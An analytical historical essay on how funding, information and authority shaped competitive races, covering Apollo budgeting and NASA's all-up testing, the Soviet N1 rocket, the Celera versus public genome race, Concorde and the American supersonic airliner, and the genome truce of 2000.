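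| Target for the first landing | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1966 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 16.9 |
| Mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1967 (NASA's plan) | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1968 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 14.7 |

NASA would have needed about $0.4 billion more in fiscal 1963 to get six months ahead of its plan, but it would have spent that much less in 1965 and 1966. It would have used the extra money to buy spacecraft parts sooner and put more people to work on the rockets. Gaining a full year would have required $1.7 billion more over the first two years and raised the five-year total by $1.8 billion. Most of that increase would have paid for the second six months.

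Webb called the 1966 plan a "crash, high-risk effort". NASA would have to test all the rocket's stages in parallel and develop alternative components in case the first choice failed, and its contractors would have to work double and triple shifts. There would be no room for a serious failure in any test or flight. Webb also warned that NASA had no better than an even chance of meeting any target set so far ahead, and Bell expected delays of up to a year. Kennedy could therefore have paid for the 1966 plan and still had to wait until late 1967 for a landing.

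Delaying the landing was expected to save money at first, but later costs would offset much or all of the saving. If NASA spent $0.9 billion less in fiscal 1964, its target date would move back a year, but more than half of that saving would be gone by 1967, with the landing still more than a year away. In a November 1963 draft that NASA later published, Bureau of the Budget staff estimated that landing one or two years late would save $100 million to $200 million in the next budget but add at least $200 million to the total cost, because NASA would have to pay its engineers for longer.

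### The meeting of November 21, 1962

Holmes wanted the extra $400 million immediately. Webb refused to ask Congress for it or take it from NASA's other programmes, and Holmes complained to the press. Kennedy called them both to the White House and secretly taped the discussion. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records what they said.

Kennedy asked whether the money would save six months. Webb said he doubted it would save much time. Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, thought that NASA could schedule the landing six months earlier, but that if a crash programme ran into trouble, fixing the problems might take longer than working at a steadier pace. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, cited Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space. NASA had expected it to take 18 to 24 months, but it took 39, largely because of a structural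 weakness in the rocket and a fault in its guidance system. Only Holmes argued that a shortage of money was already delaying the work.

Webb also worried about where the money would go. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Moon rocket, when NASA had planned for 3,900. McDonnell wanted to spend $25 million a month on the Gemini spacecraft, and Webb had allowed it $16 million. Both companies had engineers to spare. If Kennedy announced that the Moon came before everything else, Webb expected the companies to use the announcement against him whenever he tried to hold down costs.

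Kennedy told Webb that it would be very serious if NASA's failure to give the Moon enough priority left the United States six months behind the Soviet Union. He said he could justify such enormous spending only "because we hope to beat them". Webb wanted to aim for leadership in space generally, and Kennedy answered that landing on the Moon was the way to prove that leadership.

In December, Kennedy asked again whether more money could speed up the Moon program. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told him that about $100 million could make an important difference to the rocket's schedule if it came very soon. But Kennedy neither added money nor ordered a faster schedule, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was building a Moon rocket, so he had less reason to hurry. And although he badly wanted to win, most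 of the people who would have spent the money could not promise him that it would help.

### What Congress cut in 1963

NASA had hoped for $6.2 billion in fiscal 1964, and Kennedy asked Congress for $5.7 billion. By September 1963 the House of Representatives was preparing to cut his request by more than a tenth. The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) describes a meeting that month at which Kennedy told Webb that space had "lost a lot of its glamour". No American astronaut was due to fly for a year, and Kennedy thought that unless the Soviets did something spectacular, he would have to defend Apollo for its military value instead of its prestige. In November the Senate also voted for a large cut, and NASA ended up with $5.1 billion, which was still $1.3 billion more than the year before.

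Webb's public statements are a poor guide to how much this cut slowed Apollo, because he was trying to protect his budget both before and after it. Seamans (2005) recalls in his *Project Apollo* that Webb often told congressional committees that even a small cut would rule out a landing within the decade. After this much larger cut, according to the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, he said only that a landing by then was possible if everything went well.

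According to the budget papers, NASA had roughly $3.9 billion for the lunar landing programme in fiscal 1964 after the cuts, slightly more than the $3.7 billion in Bell's option for a landing in late 1968. It planned to spend about $4.2 billion in 1965, compared with $3.5 billion in Bell's option. By the 1962 estimates, NASA could comfortably afford a landing in 1968.

After Holmes resigned in June, his successor, George Mueller, asked two NASA engineers, John Disher and Del Tischler, to review the schedule. After two weeks they reported that, with the funding NASA could expect, it was unlikely to land anyone on the Moon within the decade at an acceptable risk. They gave it about an even chance of making a first attempt by late 1971. An extra $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion over three years could bring that forward by one or two years, to late 1969 at the earliest, and would even reduce the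 total cost.

According to a NASA historian's note, Seamans found the briefing unsatisfactory and asked for all copies to be withdrawn. The 1962 cost estimates had evidently been much too low. Dryden had warned Kennedy that space projects usually cost two or three times the first estimate, and each technical problem added both time and cost.

### Fewer test flights

Mueller kept the deadline mainly by cutting test flights. NASA had planned to test its rockets stage by stage, adding a working upper stage only after the one below had flown successfully. On October 31, 1963, Mueller told NASA's centres to use all-up testing instead. The first Saturn V, the rocket for the Moon missions, would fly with every stage working and a complete spacecraft on top.

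NASA's plan of October 1962 included six uncrewed development flights of the Saturn V. Mueller's *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963) still listed six, with the first crew on the seventh rocket in April 1968. But Mueller told planners to allow for a crew on the third rocket if the first two flights succeeded. He also cancelled all crewed flights on the smaller Saturn I, which had numbered six in the earlier plan.

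Many of NASA's rocket engineers disliked the idea. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, where Wernher von Braun's team was developing the Saturn V, the staff were "incredulous", according to NASA's *Project Apollo*. They had tested rockets step by step since their days in Germany. Each uncrewed flight gives engineers another chance to find a hidden fault before anyone is on board. A fault that appears in one flight out of five has a 64 per cent chance of staying hidden through two flights, but only a 26 per cent chance through six.

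Mueller thought his method was sounder as well as faster. He argued in Air & Space's *A&S Interview* that NASA was bound to lose a stage at some point, so it might as well fly them all together and might get all its data from one launch instead of three, four or five. He also objected to "dead-end" tests of equipment that NASA would have to modify heavily before a real mission. If NASA had made six step-by-step flights, not all of them would have tested the upper stages, so the calculation above overstates what NASA gave up.

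Von Braun wrote to Mueller within days that he saw no fundamental reason against all-up testing, though he wanted NASA to prepare fallback plans. He later said that NASA could not have landed on the Moon as early as 1969 without it. His statement is good evidence because his own team had resisted the method. Mueller acknowledged the risk to the programme, saying in Missouri S&T's *George Mueller* that if all-up testing had failed, "the whole Apollo program and my reputation would have ...".

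NASA probably learned more from each flight with all-up testing, but it used the gain to fly fewer tests rather than to learn more from the same number. Mueller had originally wanted two successful flights before a crew flew on the Saturn V, but NASA put the crew of Apollo 8 on the third one even though every stage of the second had gone wrong in some way.

In 1969 Mueller wanted to go further and have Apollo 10 land on the Moon instead of rehearsing in orbit around it. He thought the safest way to achieve a landing was to make as few flights as possible. He lost that argument, partly because the crew and the mission managers wanted the practice.

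It is hard to say how many months Mueller saved. Disher and Tischler had forecast late 1971, and within weeks of his order NASA's official target was late 1968. But official targets were always optimistic, and an introduction to his memo credits him with only "at least several months".

### The rocket the Soviet Union could not test

The Soviet leadership did not approve a Moon landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and NASA concludes that the leadership never gave the programme enough money. The Soviet Union was also paying for a separate attempt to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing.

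Korolev's Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, compared with the Saturn V's five. NASA fired complete first stages on the ground before it flew them. To save money and time, Korolev did not build a test stand large enough to do the same, so all 30 engines ran together for the first time in flight.

The N1 flew four times, and each flight failed before the first stage had finished its work:

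| Launch | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1969 | A fire broke out, and the control system shut down the engines after just over a minute |
| July 1969 | The rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, less than three weeks before the American landing |
| June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control |
| November 1972 | The rocket exploded seconds before the first stage was due to separate |

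A test stand would probably have revealed some of the engine faults, though perhaps not the cause of the roll. Like Mueller, the Soviet engineers flew all their stages together from the start, but Mueller could skip the stage-by-stage flights because NASA had already tested the stages on the ground.

More money would therefore have helped the Soviet programme in a way that it might not have helped Apollo in 1962, because it could have paid for a test stand. The Soviet Union might still not have won, because it had started late and bureaucratic battles among its space organisations slowed the work further.

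### The lunar module

The lunar module ultimately set the date of the Apollo landing. The historian Dwayne Day, writing for NASA, points out that no module capable of landing was available until the summer of 1969. He doubts that more money, in 1962 or later, would have made one available sooner, because the designers had basic technical problems to solve and were not short of people. The Apollo 1 fire set back the whole schedule by more than a year, but the module was late even with that extra time.

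Events in the last year of the race support Day's view. In August 1968 the lunar module was so far behind schedule that NASA planned Apollo 8 without one, and the one that flew on Apollo 10 in May 1969 was too heavy to land. If Kennedy had funded a 1966 landing, NASA would probably have had the rockets and the main spacecraft early but still lacked a way to put anyone on the surface.

Day's claim is difficult to prove for any sum of money. The crash plan would have paid engineers to develop alternative components in parallel, and one of those might have worked sooner. But NASA could have started the module earlier without spending more. It did not decide until 1962 to leave the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and send down a separate, lighter landing craft. It was ready to announce this choice in July, but Wiesner objected, and the argument went on until November 7. NASA did not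 name Grumman as the builder until that day, almost eighteen months after Kennedy had set the goal. The argument alone took four months, not much less than Holmes had hoped to gain with $400 million.

### The budget after the peak

NASA's budget peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, then declined as President Johnson paid for the Vietnam War and his social programmes. Part of the decline had always been planned. In Bell's table, spending on the late-1967 landing falls by more than half between fiscal 1964 and 1967, because most of the money is spent on developing rockets and building facilities before the main flights begin. The shrinking budget therefore did little to delay the landing, although Webb complained in December 1966 that NASA had "no financial margins" left for dealing with problems.

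It did far more damage to NASA's plans for afterwards. Neither Johnson nor Congress would pay for a large new programme, so the Saturn V had no further missions. Webb began shutting down its production in August 1968, before the rocket had carried an astronaut.

When Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, NASA was planning nine more flights to the Moon. President Nixon wanted to reduce spending, and with the race won, NASA no longer had a deadline to protect its budget. It cancelled one flight in January 1970 and two more that September, leaving Apollo 17 as the last. Thirty-nine scientists protested to Congress that the two September cancellations would eliminate much more than a third of the planned research, because each later mission could do more than the one before.

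In 1971 the White House budget staff tried to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 as well. Caspar Weinberger, the deputy director of the budget office, told Nixon in a memo that this would be a mistake, because it would encourage a belief at home and abroad that America's "best years are behind us". Nixon wrote on the memo that he agreed, and both missions flew.

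## When did the loss of money make a competitor drop out?

Losing money made a competitor drop out only when the people paying were free to leave and did not much want the prize themselves. The US Congress ended Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971 by refusing to pay for it. Britain wanted to leave the rival Concorde project in 1964 but stayed because leaving looked more expensive than continuing. In 2000, Celera's shares lost nearly three-quarters of their value in little more than a month, yet the company finished its draft of the human genome about a year ahead of schedule.

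### New money for both sides of the genome race

Celera's launch brought its rivals more money before the company had sequenced any human DNA. In May 1998, the same week as the launch, the Wellcome Trust promised an extra £110 million over seven years, raising its total to £205 million. The money would let the Sanger Centre sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth, according to the Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998). The trust had already been considering an increase, but it also said it was worried about commercial patents on DNA and ready to challenge them.

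That December, scientists in the public project agreed that they had to compete with Celera or face humiliation, and "Ramp Up or Die" became the motto at some of their laboratories, according to Salon's *The great gene race* (2000). In March 1999 the US National Human Genome Research Institute awarded more than $80 million to three American centres. The Wellcome Trust rearranged its funding to give the Sanger Centre £48 million over the next 12 months, nearly a quarter of the trust's total commitment. The Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999) said this would pay for more staff and equipment.

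Some of the money probably reached Celera's parent company, PE Corporation, later renamed Applera. Its other division made the sequencing machine that Celera used, and the company believed that the public project mainly used the same one. The machine brought in 14.5 per cent of the parent's revenue in the year to June 2000, according to Applera's *Form 10-K* (2001). The parent could therefore profit from a faster race even if Celera lost.

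BioCentury's *Celera declares the sequencing race irrelevant* (1999) reported that, a week after the new American grants, Celera said it did not matter who finished first because its real product would be the computing power to make sense of the data. But in an account of their campaign that Holmes (2001) published, Celera's publicity advisers explained that the company "couldn't be perceived as losing the race", since potential customers might go elsewhere.

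Investors were enthusiastic anyway, and Celera's shares rose from about $7 in 1999 to $276 in early 2000. The biotechnology reporter Lisa Seachrist wrote that the company had planned to raise $300 million by selling new shares, but raised $855 million by selling 3.8 million at $225 each. A further sale brought the total to $983 million, according to BioCentury's *Celera sells overallotment* (2000). This was more than three times what Venter had said sequencing the whole human genome would cost. Celera told investors it would spend the money on studying genes and proteins and on personalised medicine, so it was already preparing for its work after the race.

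### Celera's shares fall

The share sale closed on March 6, 2000. Eight days later, Clinton and Blair issued a joint statement that scientists everywhere should have free access to raw data on the human genome. Celera's shares fell 25 per cent that day, by the figures in CNNfn's *Biotech takes a beating* (2000), though Lewis, in *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*, gives 19 per cent. Venter later told Congress that biotechnology companies had lost more than $50 billion in market value in two days. (Salon's figure is $30 billion.)

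The statement did not change patent law. Venter called it harmless, since Celera had always promised to publish the genome. It also cannot explain the whole fall, because investors had begun taking profits and the shares had dropped below $200 before the two leaders spoke. On April 5 Clinton said that companies should be able to patent discoveries with specific commercial uses, and BioCentury's *Clinton* (2000) reported that Celera's shares rose 56 per cent in a day.

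| Date | Celera's share price | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of March 2000 | $276 | Peak of the biotechnology boom |
| March 14, 2000 | $142 | Clinton and Blair's statement |
| April 4, 2000 | About $74 | Three more weeks of selling |
| April 5, 2000 | $115 | Clinton's clarification |
| April 10, 2000 | $100 | Francis Collins questioned Celera's progress |
| June 26, 2000 | $112 | Joint announcement at the White House |
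| February 2001 | $47.75 | Both sides presented their drafts |
| January 2002 | $22.30 | Venter resigned |

There is no sign that sequencing slowed. On April 6 Celera announced that it had finished sequencing one person's DNA and would now assemble the pieces. *Celera cracks genetic code* (Slud, 2000) cites an analyst who said this was several months earlier than Wall Street had expected. *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D* (2000), delivered to Congress the same day, moved the completion date for the genome from the end of 2001 to 2000.

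The amount of data supports him. Celera started sequencing human DNA in September 1999 and had read 5.3 billion bases by January 10. Its final data set contained nearly 15 billion, so it read almost two-thirds of its data in the five and a half months before the White House announcement, at a faster average pace than in the first four months. That pace is consistent with a few slow weeks in March, but not with a serious interruption.

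Celera stopped at about half the coverage Venter had first planned. He told Congress that reading both ends of each piece of DNA had made the rest unnecessary. A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, because PE Corporation's *Form 10-Q* (2000) shows that Celera had $1.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It lost $25.7 million in the following quarter, and at that rate the money would have lasted more than ten years. That quarter it also earned $18.2 million in interest, almost as much as its $18.3 million in revenue, and spent 45 per cent more on research than a year earlier.

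The fall in Celera's share price mostly hurt its shareholders. A low share price deprives a company of cash only when it needs to sell more shares, and Celera had just sold plenty in its March offering. Some investors who bought in that offering sued, alleging that the prospectus was inaccurate or misleading.

If Clinton and Blair had spoken a month earlier, Celera might have raised much less money, but it would probably still have finished the draft. At the end of September 1999 it had $80 million in cash, its sister division owed it another $150 million, and it was spending about $41 million a quarter. At that rate the money would have lasted until early 2001, though rising research costs might have used it up slightly sooner.

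The public laboratories had even less reason to worry about the stock market. On March 29 they announced that they had sequenced two billion bases. They began the final phase of the project on May 9, with 85 per cent of the genome assembled, according to the Sanger Centre's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000).

### Who stayed to finish the genome

Celera gradually moved away from sequencing. By October 2000 it had read the DNA of three mouse strains, which drug companies use in research. In February 2001 it said it would spend its $1 billion on finding drugs, a riskier business with larger rewards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Celera Shares Soar on Genome Prospects*. That June it agreed to buy a drug company, Axys Pharmaceuticals.

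Venter resigned in January 2002. Tony White, who ran the parent company, said Celera needed to make room for managers with experience in drug development. The Los Angeles Times' *Co-Founder Venter Steps Down as President of Celera Genomics* attributed the move into drug development partly to pressure from investors. Celera's market value was then $1.4 billion and it held about $1 billion in cash, so investors valued the rest of the company, including its database, at only about $400 million. LabMedica's *Celera to Focus on Drug Discovery* (2002) reported that the company cut 132 jobs in June, 16 per cent of its workforce, mainly in sequencing, data, sales and administration.

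Celera still had plenty of money when it left the race, but its owners saw a better use for the money. They may have been right about the science, since Celera's drug laboratories discovered the compound that became the cancer drug ibrutinib (*Craig Venter Reflections*), though other companies made the fortune from it.

The public centres went on to finish the sequence. They had secure grants for the work and would have broken a promise by stopping. Celera had already sold its main product, access to the draft, and would have earned little from finishing a sequence that its rivals were about to give away. Because the two sides faced very different choices, their decisions don't show that people who want profit give up when the money looks poor while people who want credit carry on.

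Credit for being first does not explain their persistence very well either. The recognition from presidents, prime ministers and magazines had come in 2000, and closing gaps in the sequence was slow work that offered less glory. They were probably motivated more by a sense of obligation and the wish to keep a complete genome free for everyone.

Venter's own career is a better test of whether credit can keep a scientist working after a funder withdraws. When Celera's owners lost interest in sequencing, he and many of his colleagues moved to a non-profit institute, and in 2007 they published a shotgun sequence of Venter's own genome. Like Watson after his fellowship board turned against him, Venter still wanted to do the science and found someone else to pay for it.

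### The supersonic airliner

It is easier to see who controlled the money in the race to build a supersonic airliner, because governments on both sides of the Atlantic and in the Soviet Union paid for nearly all of the work.

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) recounts that French President Charles de Gaulle had vowed to resist "America's colonization of the skies". In June 1963 Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American World Airways, announced he was taking options on Concordes. The next day Kennedy called for an American airliner "superior to that being built in any other country in the world".

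Kennedy wanted the manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the development costs. They objected strongly, and Boeing's president, William Allen, said the government would have to pay more. Two outside reviewers advised Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, to raise the government's share to 90 per cent, stop treating the project as a race with Concorde, and build a research aircraft first. After three years of studies, Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966.

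The commercial case had weakened by then. A supersonic aircraft trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. During six months of test flights over Oklahoma City in 1964, the share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 90 to 73 per cent. After further tests, officials concluded that the airliner could never fly supersonically over land. Boeing thought it might sell 1,200 aircraft without this restriction but only 500 with it.

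Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further funding, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46. Opponents called the aircraft a multibillion-dollar gamble, a poor choice of national priorities and a danger to the environment. President Nixon lobbied hard for it but lost 17 Republican senators, according to TIME's *How the SST Died*. A senator who supported the project had warned at a White House briefing that about 53,000 jobs were involved, according to a transcript at the Ford Library.

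Boeing could not have carried on alone. It had borrowed heavily to build the 747 jumbo jet, and its bank debt eventually reached $1.2 billion, a record for any company. In 1970 its banks refused to lend more. After the Senate vote, Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers, dispersed its designers and closed the factory where it was building the prototype, according to TIME's *Half a Wing for the SST*.

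In May the House voted to revive the project, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37 and then approved termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines by 92 to 3 (The Press, *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971). Even if the Senate had voted to continue, Boeing would have had to reassemble a team it had already broken up. Celera's scientists, by contrast, stayed at work while the company's share price fell and partly recovered.

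### Why Britain stayed in

Britain's Labour government also wanted to cancel Concorde. It took office in 1964 with a large balance-of-payments deficit and looked for expensive prestige projects to cut, but ministers discovered that the Concorde agreement with France was a full international treaty. According to *A Treaty too Far* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002), Britain might have had to pay heavy penalties if it withdrew, and officials argued that this could cost even more than continuing.

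The treaty, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty* (1962), has only seven articles, which divide the work, costs and sales income equally between the two countries. None covers how a partner could leave or what it would have to pay. A minister told the UK Parliament in 1974 that there was also no provision for one country to continue alone. Britain therefore feared a penalty that nobody had fixed, and it never found out how much it would have had to pay.

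The treaty was an obstacle mainly because France wanted Concorde. If both governments had wanted to stop, they could have agreed to. Britain had also wanted the aircraft when it signed, and Johnman and Lynch conclude that both countries put political and technological aims ahead of economic ones.

Those aims had to justify the project, because it never made a profit. The partners built only 20 Concordes. Their two national airlines took seven each, and the other six never carried passengers. According to Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts*, the airlines got some of theirs for far below the list price.

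The Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, two months before Concorde. In June 1973 one broke up in front of the crowd at the Paris Air Show, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. The Soviet Union still began passenger service with the aircraft in 1977, but ended it after seven months, soon after another crash. This case is weak evidence about the effect of losing money, since the same state paid for the design, the factory and the airline. The aircraft was unreliable, and its backers had already won the part of the prize they could win by flying first.

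### Who could stop the money

Some people who wanted to win depended on others who could stop the project. Nixon wanted the American airliner but needed Congress to pay for it, and Venter wanted to keep sequencing but depended on Applera for money.

| Competitor | Who could stop the money | What stopping would have cost them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera, after its draft | Applera | Little, since it had already sold access to the draft | Turned to drugs |
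| Public genome centres | The Wellcome Trust and the US government | A broken promise and an unfinished genome | Finished in 2003 |
| Boeing | Congress | Jobs, termination payments and nearly $1 billion already spent | Ended in 1971 |
| Concorde | The British and French governments | Perhaps heavy penalties, and for France a national ambition | Entered service |
| Tu-144 | The Soviet government | A public admission of failure | Withdrawn in 1978 |

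A funding cut, then, makes a competitor drop out when the funder can withdraw and does not itself want the prize. Congress met both conditions in 1971. Britain in 1964 did not much want the prize but could not withdraw. The Wellcome Trust could have reduced its support for the public genome project, but it wanted a free genome as much as the scientists did, and it responded to Celera by increasing its funding.

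Boeing's case also suggests that losing money makes a competitor drop out only when nobody else replaces the lost funding. Boeing's banks would not lend, and no other backer replaced Congress. Watson and Venter needed far less money and had admirers who could help them. Withdrawing money is probably more likely to stop an expensive project than a determined scientist, even when both are in a race to be first.

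This rule fits only a few cases, and it risks being circular if the only evidence that a funder did not want the prize is that it stopped paying. For Boeing's airliner, there is evidence from before the funding vote. Outside reviewers had advised against a race with Concorde more than seven years earlier, and some members of Congress had argued for years that the aircraft was not worth having. The evidence on Applera is more mixed. Celera said in 1999 that it did not matter who finished first, but it said so just after its rivals had received $80 million to beat it.

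## What other than money slowed or ended these races?

Apart from losing money, a competitor might slow down because it learned what its rival was doing, a superior ordered it to, or the two sides agreed to share the credit or work as partners. Of these, only the agreement to share credit between Celera and the public genome project ended a race, and by then both had nearly finished. The longest delay, which nobody planned, was the three years the Soviet Union lost in the race to the Moon, largely because its leaders did not believe the Americans were serious.

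### Three years of disbelief in Moscow

When Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, the Soviet Union was well ahead in space, and its government did not immediately respond. Siddiqi writes in *A secret uncovered* that neither Korolev nor Dmitry Ustinov, who ran the government's commission on military industry, saw how serious the American commitment was.

They began to change their minds in 1963, partly because the American press reported so much on Apollo. That July, Korolev put the Moon at the top of his list of uses for the N1 rocket, which he had previously wanted for almost everything from military satellites to a flight to Mars. The government still hesitated because it had more urgent needs at home and was trying to catch up with American nuclear forces.

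In January 1964 NASA launched a Saturn I that could lift more than any Soviet rocket, and in May it launched another carrying a dummy Apollo capsule. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* reports that one of Korolev's engineers told Siddiqi the May launch may have prompted Korolev to act. On July 17 Korolev met with Khrushchev, who approved a Moon landing. The formal decree followed on August 3.

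Siddiqi found a draft of this decree in a Moscow archive. The draft set the landing for 1967 or 1968, about two years ahead of Kennedy's deadline. In a covering letter, Korolev and six other officials promised that the plan would strengthen "our country's priority" in space. They expected the lunar programme to cost the equivalent of about $4 billion. By the start of 1973 the landing project had cost about $7.2 billion, though Siddiqi warns that any conversion from roubles is very rough.

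The Soviet Union had moved more slowly because it mistakenly believed that nobody else was racing. News of a rival made it speed up, and NASA's publicity helped to correct the mistake. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, noted at the time that the Soviet Union could learn a good deal about American space technology by closely reading the technical reports and advertisements in the professional press.

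### What the Americans knew

The Americans had much less information about the Soviet programme. In his *Memorandum for the President* of November 1962, Bell told Kennedy there was no evidence yet that the Soviet Union was developing a rocket big enough for a Moon landing or learning to assemble a lunar spacecraft in orbit from several smaller launches. He was only partly right. The Soviet government had not approved a landing, but it had approved work on the N1 rocket in 1960 and again in September 1962.

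Bell concluded that the United States probably did not need "extreme measures" to reach the Moon first, but he used this only to argue against a crash programme. Although the same memo contained a slower plan that would probably still have reached the Moon within the decade, he recommended NASA's faster one.

By September 1963 Kennedy found the Soviet silence a nuisance. The Space Review reports that he told Webb it would be much better "if we knew what the hell they were doing". In the transcripts released by the JFK Library (2011), he predicted "open season" on the space programme the next year if neither country did anything spectacular. The silence had made the race harder to justify to the people paying for it, but Kennedy did not take this as a reason to slow down. His enthusiasm returned in November, when he visited Cape Canaveral and learned that the next Saturn I would lift more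 than any Soviet rocket.

### Races against nobody

People have raced even harder against rivals who had dropped out or never started. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two examples, the American projects to build an atomic bomb and long-range missiles. Both were races for security, so losing could have been far worse than embarrassing.

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would have one first. President Roosevelt approved the work in October 1941. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme, because a bomb would take three or four years and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he left the American project. No other scientist resigned, although Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had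 the same information, according to a reader of Belfield's essay.

In 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961. The new estimate in 1961 was four, while the United States had about forty. Officials classified this estimate above Top Secret, and the American build-up continued.

Belfield chose these cases as cautionary tales and accepts that they cannot show how common such mistakes are. Governments also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. American analysts thought the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one four years after the war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'", a shorter version of the argument, calls the nuclear scientists "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little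 they knew.

It is harder to explain why so few people slowed down once they knew the truth. Belfield thinks stopping a crash project is probably harder than not starting one, because many people have a stake in it once it is under way. He contrasts the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. President Nixon announced the end of the American programme in 1969. The Soviet programme had powerful backers, and Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, so they expanded theirs. Even a true announcement that a race is over may not slow a rival who cannot check it.

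Prestige makes a race harder to slow or end, because the competitors usually make promises in public. If NASA had missed Kennedy's deadline, the United States would have looked foolish whether or not the Soviet Union was building a Moon rocket. A competitor that learns its rival is far behind also has little reason to give up, because it can probably win.

Scientists in the DNA race also misjudged their competition. Watson and Crick hurried in February 1953 because they expected Pauling to correct his mistake at any moment, but he had turned to magnetism, so the threat was smaller than they believed. Franklin had more reason to hurry than she realized, because she did not know that she had two rivals that month.

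Accurate information is most likely to slow competitors who have made no public promises and are hurrying only because they fear being beaten. Many scientists are in that position. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey, for example, greatly overestimated their risk of being scooped. Better information would probably have persuaded some of them to take longer over their work.

### Bragg's order

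Bragg's order to leave DNA to King's College kept Watson and Crick from building models for about fourteen months. He thought Wilkins deserved a fair chance at the problem, and he wanted Crick to finish his doctorate. LitCharts' *The Double Helix*, a study guide to Watson's memoir, adds that Bragg feared he might otherwise have to put up with Crick for the rest of his career.

Watson and Crick obeyed Bragg, partly because they already knew their first model was wrong. Watson had ignored his fellowship board when it told him to go back to Copenhagen, but Bragg had more power over him because he ran the laboratory where Watson wanted to stay.

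Crick kept thinking about DNA after the order stopped the model building. In 1952, in a tea queue at a meeting, he told Franklin that the odd X-ray pattern troubling her was an accident and that she should dismiss it. He was right, but she ignored him and spent months on the wrong path, as Klug recounts. If the two laboratories had worked together, she might have taken his advice more seriously.

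Bragg lifted the ban within days of Pauling's manuscript reaching Cambridge. He and Pauling had been rivals since the early 1930s, when both were working out the structures of silicate minerals. Bragg later called his failure to find the alpha helix before Pauling the "greatest fiasco of my scientific life". Watson argued that Pauling would soon propose a better structure, and the group at King's seemed divided and stuck.

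The order had two weaknesses. Bragg controlled only his own laboratory, so keeping the ban after Pauling entered the race in California would have helped Pauling. Bragg also wanted Cambridge to win. He had been willing to give up the problem to colleagues in London, whom the same research council paid, but not to lose it to Pauling. A ban of this kind is likely to last only if whoever imposes it has authority over every serious competitor and does not much care which of them wins.

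The US government may have slowed Pauling without intending to. He had asked Wilkins for the King's data, and Wilkins put off sending it to give the British scientists more time with it. Wilkins later said that Pauling could have seen the data if he had come to London, but the American authorities had taken away his passport because of his politics, according to Times Higher Education. Even with a passport, he might well not have gone to look. The historian Pnina Abir-Am thinks he was casual about DNA and paid too little attention to the work at King's, according to Pharmaceutical Intelligence.

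### The genome truce

By the spring of 2000 both sides in the genome race had reasons to accept a tie. Celera was further ahead in assembling its sequence, but its shares had fallen, and many scientists had lost respect for Venter because of his attacks on the public project. The public project had data covering most of the genome but had put only about half of it in order. President Clinton was tired of the quarrel. "Fix it," he wrote to his science adviser, "make these guys work together."

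TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000) describes how Collins and Venter made peace. Patrinos, of the Department of Energy, had been urging Collins for months to do so, and in April Collins agreed to try. It helped that Venter had just sequenced the fruit fly genome with Gerald Rubin, an academic the public scientists trusted, and had released the data as promised. On May 7 Patrinos invited both men to his house for pizza and beer. Patrinos said he had never seen them so tense, but they came back for a second meeting and a third.

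They agreed to announce their drafts together and to publish at the same time, though in separate papers. They also agreed that a gene should be patentable only once someone understood what it did, and that they would try not to criticise each other in public.

The truce ended the contest over who would be first but did not give the scientists more time. It committed both sides to a joint announcement on June 26, seven weeks after the first meeting, and neither was really ready. The public project's assembly program first worked four days before the announcement. Phil Green, who had warned his colleagues about Venter two years earlier, called the chosen finishing point "wholly arbitrary" (Travis, *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*). Neither draft came close to the accuracy standard scientists had previously agreed on.

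The goodwill did not last. Sulston remembers that the Wellcome Trust wanted everyone to be "cheerful and nice" on the day, and that he and his colleagues were outraged when Tony Blair's speech mentioned Celera but not the Sanger Centre. The two papers appeared in the same week of February 2001, but in rival journals. The public scientists chose *Nature* after objecting to the terms on which *Science* would let Celera keep its data on its own website. By 2002 leading scientists on the two sides were arguing in print about whether Celera had sequenced the genome by itself.

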